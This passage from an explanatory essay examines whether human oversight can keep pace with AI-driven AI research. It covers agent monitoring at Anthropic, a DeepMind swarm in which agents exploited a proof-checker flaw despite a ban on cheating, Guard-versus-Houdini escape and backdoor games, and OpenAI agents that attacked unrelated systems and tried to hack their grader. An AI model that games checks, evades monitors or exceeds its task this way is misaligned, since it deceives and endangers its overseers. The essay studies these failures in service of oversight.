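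How much a falling share matters depends on what reviewers are looking for. If they pick 300 items at random and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all items have one, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. Reading a small share is therefore enough to measure how common a fault is, but it will probably miss a single disastrous item, because the chance that a random sample includes that item equals the share read. In the six-month row, that chance is 9% after two years.

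### Who supervises the work at Anthropic

The most detailed public figures on supervision come from Anthropic, which began publishing them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures are based on a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

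Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work Claude does, so the rating came from Anthropic's own model.

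The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to be a rating error alone, but nobody can extrapolate from it, because it amounts to 4.7 doublings in five months and two more would take the share past 100%. The share can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude's help would not otherwise have happened. Most respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

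"Only supervise" can mean anything from reading every line to glancing at a summary. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. That is roughly one decision per agent every 80 seconds, so people can't have approved most of them. An automated system screens each action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A rate that low could mean that the agents behave well or that the filter misses a lot.

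A second system reviews what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that the system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and sends about 50 of the highest priority to people. Anthropic's reviewers therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full time, and Anthropic has about 3,500 employees.

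If the ranking is good, the top 50 transcripts are far more informative than 50 chosen at random. But a kind of misbehaviour that the system doesn't detect won't reach the top of the list, and adding reviewers at the end of the process wouldn't fix that. Reading some unflagged transcripts at random would at least give an estimate of how much the system misses.

### What happens to human attention

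*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce, calls human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. By August, agents that staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and the whole week if that output doubled in six months.

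Staff have responded by spending more time managing agents. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. It includes building tools that show what the agents are doing, which can be a better use of time than reading transcripts. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, sees the shift as an example of what safety researchers studying people who work with automation have found since the early 1980s, which is that automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, and not simply less work. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), he also observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business.

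Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, so people are still involved. Making the agents ten times as fast would cut a session to 82% of its current length if people didn't change, while eliminating the waits would cut it to 20%. A company in a race would therefore gain much more from skipping the waits than from a faster model. That creates a strong temptation to remove people, even though they use some of that time to check the work.

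### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial still checked most of what AI gave them. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. As a group, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew their projects very well and were responsible for them, so they were probably more careful than most developers.

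That level of care would be hard to keep up with today's volume of code. If reviewing took 9% of a developer's time and the amount of code rose eightfold, as it has for Anthropic's engineers, reviewing would take 72%. This calculation is crude, because better code needs less cleaning up and some of it hardly needs reading. Still, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there.

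Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the main codebase. When Anthropic tested the tool on its past changes, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool adds to human review. The test doesn't show that Claude could replace the engineers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and Claude might have missed. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because a tool that flagged every change would catch every bug and still be useless.

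Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so code is increasingly reviewed by the same model that wrote it or a closely related one. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, but independently, only 4% of faults get past both. If both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get through. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own work to better work by people suggests that reviews by models from one family are far from independent.

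### Half an hour at a simulated conference

The clearest example of speed comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They set up a simulated scientific conference where 100 AI agents were to work together as peers on 71 formal mathematics problems. According to the news site tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had nearly the same instructions but different mathematical specialties. The instructions prohibited the agents from cheating. A lightweight program checked their proofs, and they could share what they learned in a common library.

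According to the paper's timeline, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the simulation began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw that made the checker accept false proofs. The exploit spread through the library, and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Within 27 minutes they had used it on all 34 remaining problems, averaging one every 48 seconds, compared with one every minute and a half for the correct solutions.

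The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter resisted. Without human prompting, the agents that resisted audited the false proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints with the organisers, staged a boycott and proposed repairs to the checker. Their efforts didn't save the contest. Agents' warnings can help in time only if something acts on them within minutes, such as a rule that pauses the library after a certain number of complaints.

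A person who checked once an hour would have had a 45% chance of checking during those 27 minutes, and one who checked once a day would have had about a 2% chance. Doubling the number of people who check daily would hardly help. The protection has to be in place beforehand, either as a limit on what agents can do or as an automatic check on each action, like the one at Anthropic.

This was a single run with a weak checker, so the 14% isn't a reliable estimate of how often models cheat in general. The damage was also easy to undo, since anyone can run the proofs through a better checker. Speed is a much more serious problem when the result can't be reversed, as with a deleted database or a payment. The problem also depends little on how fast models improve. A better model might find the flaw sooner, but 27 minutes is already too short for most human review.

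### Telling good work from bad

More reviewers or faster alarms don't help if people can't judge what the AI has done. Computers can check mathematics and much of programming. Research is harder to check because a write-up can be fluent but wrong, as GPT-6 Astra's account of its pilot experiment for Epoch AI was.

Epoch AI found a similar problem when it tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes its answer as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI could tell the agents had fallen short because it had a human result to compare against, which nobody has for a really new technique.

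METR's researchers could also still see that the evaluations AI designed for them were useless. In these cases, experts are still better at judging research than the models are at doing it, so the work is not yet too difficult for them to check. But finding the flaws took expert time, which becomes scarcer as AI produces more work to check. Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones and more often suspect that they are being tested, so their good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

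AI can help people check work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had a model write criticisms of summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

A related method is debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people questions about long stories that they couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two human experts, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither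 the story nor a debate.

These results are encouraging, but the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, and a quotation can settle that kind of dispute. If a judge has all the facts about a training run but doesn't understand them, quotations won't help. The models in these trials are also old by now, and better models could give more useful criticism but also argue more persuasively for a wrong answer.

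### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

If people can't judge the most capable models, they could have an AI they trust do it for them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They had many pairs of models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to escape it.

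They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game. Its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, measures its general ability. If two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

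| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. At this gap, none of the games produces an overseer that people should rely on.

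The trends vary more than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the Guards but not the Houdinis. In Mafia it helped both, but the Guards improved faster. The Houdinis gained more than the Guards only in Backdoor Code, mostly because more of their faulty programs ran as intended. Among the programs that ran, those written by more capable models hid the fault no better. So the result that sounds worst for software review partly reflects programming skill rather than deception.

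The percentages in the table already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself. Once trusted, that model checks the next, and so on until the strongest model has been checked. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

A chain of oversight steps can help only if the overseer already has the advantage when both players are equally capable. Suppose both roles gain one game point for each point of general ability, and the gap in general ability is 400 points. In an even game, a single step across that gap succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time. If the rules instead give the overseer, called the Guard, a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, a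 two-step chain 58% and a three-step chain 56%.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have large limitations. The Houdinis were instructed to misbehave, and role-playing an escape is different from escaping. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The Guards were AI models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't measure what people or current models can do. The framework is more useful than the numbers because it shows what has to be true for oversight to keep up.

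Faster progress also leaves a trusted overseer further behind the newest model. Suppose a company needs six months of use and testing before it trusts a model as an overseer. Anthropic's models used to improve by about 15 index points a year and now improve by about 29, so a six-month-old overseer would have been 7 or 8 points behind the newest model before, and would be 14 or 15 behind now.

Engels and colleagues also derive a half-life for control. If oversight of each new AI generation has a chance p of failing permanently, and a new generation arrives every τ months, the probability of still being in control after t months is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a 10% risk per generation, this probability falls to one half after between six and seven generations. That takes more than three years if generations arrive every six months, but 13 months if they arrive every two months. Faster generations can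 therefore shorten the time people stay in control even if oversight of each generation is as good as before. The formula isn't a forecast, because it assumes that the risk stays the same and that no failure can be repaired.

### Whether the remaining human steps keep people in control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process they belong to, and that the steps left to people preserve their control. If he is right, the 26% at Anthropic is much less alarming than it sounds, because a director who delegates every experiment still controls the research as long as they choose the questions and can refuse the results.

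There is good evidence that people's choices still add something. Anthropic asked newer models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had steered a Claude session in an unhelpful direction. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, so the exact figures are doubtful. The contrast still suggests that Claude would be useful for a second opinion, but that letting it make the decisions would lose many of the researchers' good choices.

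Human steps could remain in place and still become formalities, since a person can click "approve" on every result without being able to say what would have justified refusing. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude and taken over from it less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company takes this as a sign that Claude's work has improved, which is probably most of the explanation, but both would also become less frequent if reviewers had stopped looking closely. One employee says of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

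To settle this disagreement, a company could secretly add known errors to a small share of its agents' work and measure how many its reviewers catch as volume grows. A steady catch rate would support Narayanan, while a falling one would mean that people are losing control of the process even though they still approve all the work. Counting human steps can't settle the disagreement because it would miss that decline.

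Others think oversight can grow along with capability if people use AI to do most of the checking. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) sets out conditions for this in software projects. Machines must do every check that can be automated, so that governing each software change takes less effort as the number of changes rises. The project must record every lasting decision that agents rely on, along with its source, and agents must confirm that the record is current before they start work. Agents may propose revisions to those decisions, but only an accountable person can accept them. People therefore spend their effort on lasting decisions, which are much less frequent than software changes.

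The best way for people to keep up with the growing volume of changes is to review only those that involve a decision. If decisions grow by 20% a year while changes quadruple, a reviewing staff that also grows by 20% can keep up indefinitely. But this works only if decisions stay rare. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, initiatives and tools from staff working with capable models, far more than it can pursue, and each one needs a decision. Someone also has to notice when a change that looks routine is really a decision, and if agents do this, people may never see the cases that matter most.

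AI may also improve the methods of oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of getting a stronger model to perform well when only a weaker one supervises it. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The result is promising for parts of oversight that have a reliable score, which are also the parts people have the least trouble checking.

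All these arrangements still need people who can recognise bad work when the tools disagree, and people usually learn that by doing the work themselves. At Anthropic, junior staff made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and now make up 9%. That won't weaken review this year, since experienced engineers do most of it. If other companies do the same, there may be fewer experienced engineers in ten years, when the work will be harder to judge.

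## Whether companies and governments can react in time

Reviewers inside an AI company see its newest models first. Outside evaluators, regulators and legislatures learn about them later, and then need time to decide on a response and carry it out. Capability keeps growing in the meantime. The number of times it doubles is the length of the delay divided by the doubling time.

### A November review of July's models

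On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, about 3.7 months earlier. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would double over that period. At the original doubling time of seven months, it would grow by 44%.

Most of the delay was time METR's team spent working at Anthropic. The team started there 28 days after 15 July, stayed for 78 days and published a week later. It was also preparing its broader assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, so a review alone might have been quicker. But METR's review of Anthropic's February report also took more than two months to publish, coming out on 8 May.

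METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did no harm in this case. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the public may have been due a warning in July that it did not get until November.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the work, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

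Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

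Anthropic acknowledged some doubt, saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Still, readers of the public wording could easily have imagined a figure like 1.5, which would have been much further from the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's later estimates from Anthropic's capability index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores. With estimates this imprecise, a company can argue for a long time that the figure has or hasn't reached 2, and it has an interest in choosing the answer that lets it continue as before.

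Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company already has. That reading is reasonable, but the policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. METR instead used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period it suspects was unusually slow for Anthropic. If an earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

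Because the policy uses the word "expects", a slow review could still finish in time. If Anthropic forecasts that it will cross the threshold in four months, METR can begin its review immediately and finish around when Anthropic crosses it. This works only if Anthropic acts on the forecast.

### Legal timetables

Legislatures take much longer to react than evaluators. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's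 *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July models to METR's review | 3.7 months | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Guterres's call to his deadline | 12 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| EU amendment to the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| EU amendment to the remaining high-risk duties | 24 months | 6.7 | 3.5 |

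The numbers of doublings are not forecasts, because they are calculated by assuming that the time horizon keeps growing at a constant rate, and nobody has shown that it will. Starting from a working week, 6.7 doublings would extend the time horizon to tasks that take a person about two years.

A delay also doesn't by itself make a law obsolete. A duty to test a hiring system for discrimination, for example, makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. The leading companies also still have obligations in Europe despite the postponement, because the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

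Laws with fixed numerical thresholds are more vulnerable to rapid progress. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The definition therefore misses some models it was presumably meant to cover, about a year after the law passed. Anthropic may still fall under the law because of its larger models.

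The longer a response takes, the earlier the warning has to come. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A response that takes 3.7 months needs a warning at about 80 hours, and one that takes two years needs a warning at about an hour and a half, which the best models passed in 2025. Hardly anyone would have supported strict rules because a model could do an hour and a half of programming. Legislators would have to pass the rules in advance and have them take effect when a later measurement meets a set condition.

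In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei has since concluded that institutions must speed up and AI must also slow down.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He does not propose to stop training models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause were mistaken because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now because current models show many of the relevant failures.

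Amodei changed his mind because AI is speeding up AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

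That period, counted from September 2026, ends before Guterres's deadline and before any of the EU's postponed duties apply. The estimate is based on worry rather than calculation, but anyone who shares that worry can't rely on those timetables.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with their supervisors.
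- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators would reduce the delay. In the July case, they could have started 28 days sooner and would already have known Anthropic's systems. They might not make more evidence public, because a company could still redact it, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

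Anthropic committed to this step in September and was working with such evaluators by November, so a company can act within a few months when it wants to. Amodei (2026) then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

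A limit on the speed of AI progress requires a reliable way to measure that speed. With estimates as uncertain as METR's, people would keep disputing whether anyone had exceeded a limit of twice the old pace. Regulators could instead limit something easier to count, such as compute for experiments, but they would then miss gains from better ideas.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has much to gain from rules that keep everyone in their current positions. This is a reason for governments to set the limits, as Amodei's proposed legislation would partly do, but it does not show that the limits are unnecessary.

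In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the minimum standards and the liability rules but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still far from adequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer behaviour. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company can have some of this influence without being ahead. Mowshowitz takes these admissions as an argument against racing for the lead.

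### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific suggestion in November. Developers would agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit, so the time between limits would depend on progress in oversight.

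Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not know what they will be, and he expects current methods of auditing models to work less well by then. He wants developers to have shared standards for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them.

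Developers may have only about half a year from the date of Pachocki's post to agree on a measure, a limit and a milestone. This assumes that OpenAI's loss was about 0.90 in February 2026 and keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the later slope that Cotra and Denain found. It would then reach 0.70 in May or June 2027. This too is arithmetic and not a forecast, and OpenAI's unreleased model is already ahead of its public ones.

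Critics quickly objected that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Splitting the same text into 30% more tokens would reduce a loss of 0.90 to 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window, without improving the model's predictions.

Several OpenAI employees replied that the tokenizer difference is easy to correct for and that the company was not yet making a specific proposal. They are right about the correction, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives the same result with either tokenizer. The companies would also have to score their models on the same text and keep that text out of everyone's training data. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests starting more simply, with each company publishing its own curve and outsiders looking only at how fast it falls.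 But a limit on how fast the curve may fall would have penalised OpenAI in early 2026 for catching up with its own GPT-4.5.

Gaming is harder to prevent. A limit would give developers a reason to make their models look worse on a test, when they usually want them to look good. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise the loss while barely harming the abilities that matter, for example by leaving some code out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, except for a developer willing to sabotage its score on a known text. An embedded evaluator who could see the training data would probably notice such a trick.

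The most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining loss doesn't restrict improvements made after pretraining. A developer could stay at the limit and still make large gains, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover such gains.

Kaplan replied twelve days after Pachocki's post. He called loss an excellent research tool, but listed the drawbacks of basing a limit on it and wrote that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them. He also wants to work with other companies on shared measures. Anthropic had already proposed three in September, covering how much of AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its compute. These measure the process of building AI, which loss does not. None specifies a capability level at which to stop, so they would complement a capability limit but could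 not replace it.

Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit AI research itself. If developers stop training stronger models but continue to improve their methods, the improvements accumulate, and whoever trains the next model gets them all at once. The size of that jump depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. After a one-year halt in training, the same hardware would be ten times as effective at Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, but only 1.6 times as effective at the rate Gundlach measured with data and model size held fixed. Another country could also steal the improved methods and use them without any limit on training.

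Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on compute, and the second is a required delay before companies deploy a model. A METR employee, speaking personally, thinks loss is a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The retraining experiments partly support both views. Efficiency keeps improving when compute is fixed, but more slowly, so a cap would give people more time without stopping progress.

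It is also unclear who would enforce a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the discussion will build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. An agreement among competitors to delay their products can conflict with competition law, which is why Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support. Even an enforceable limit would need a condition for lifting it, and Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers know how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to continue. Without that evidence, developers might have to stop indefinitely or accept a weaker milestone for resuming. Davidmanheim would stop all training until everyone has agreed on the rules.

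### How much time slow adoption gives society

Most people will encounter these models through employers, schools and public services, which change more slowly than AI companies. Researchers disagree about how much this slower pace protects people.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the moral status of digital minds, and many of these decisions would be hard to reverse. If a century of events happened in ten years, a crisis like the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would be over in about 31 hours, although the people handling it would need as much sleep as before.

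MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for better AI to handle the decisions won't be enough, because some challenges will arrive before such AI exists and some chances to act will have passed by then. They therefore want governments to start preparing now, even though nobody knows whether the acceleration will happen.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar conclusion. Its many contributors include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as well as prominent critics of the industry such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper calls for companies to report how far they have automated their research, for governments to have a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and for emergency plans covering cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and sudden unemployment.

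In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slower because, however fast AI methods improve, AI can spread through the economy only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

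Evidence from Denmark is similar. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either and saved an average of about 3% of work time.

These figures are for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not do a day's work on their own. An agent that can do so may spread faster, because an employer can give it a whole task without reorganising everyone else's work. The studies are still good evidence that a new model does not change most workplaces within one doubling time, which gives governments some time to deal with unemployment.

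Companies and governments have much less time to deal with cyberattacks than with changes that depend on widespread AI adoption, because attackers don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the harm came directly from a developer's own agents. AI companies are also the fastest to adopt their own models, as Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research shows. Slow adoption elsewhere can increase the danger if attackers use the newest models while a hospital is still deciding whether to buy models that could find its security flaws.

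Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare, mainly by making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. That overlaps with GovAI's emergency plans, and neither depends on knowing the doubling time. The sharper disagreement is over limits on development, which would do a lot of harm if progress would have been manageable without them. Regular reporting by AI companies would help settle that disagreement and be far less burdensome. If the companies published their main indicators every month, the public's information would be about one month old instead of almost four. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow by 21% during that delay instead of doubling.
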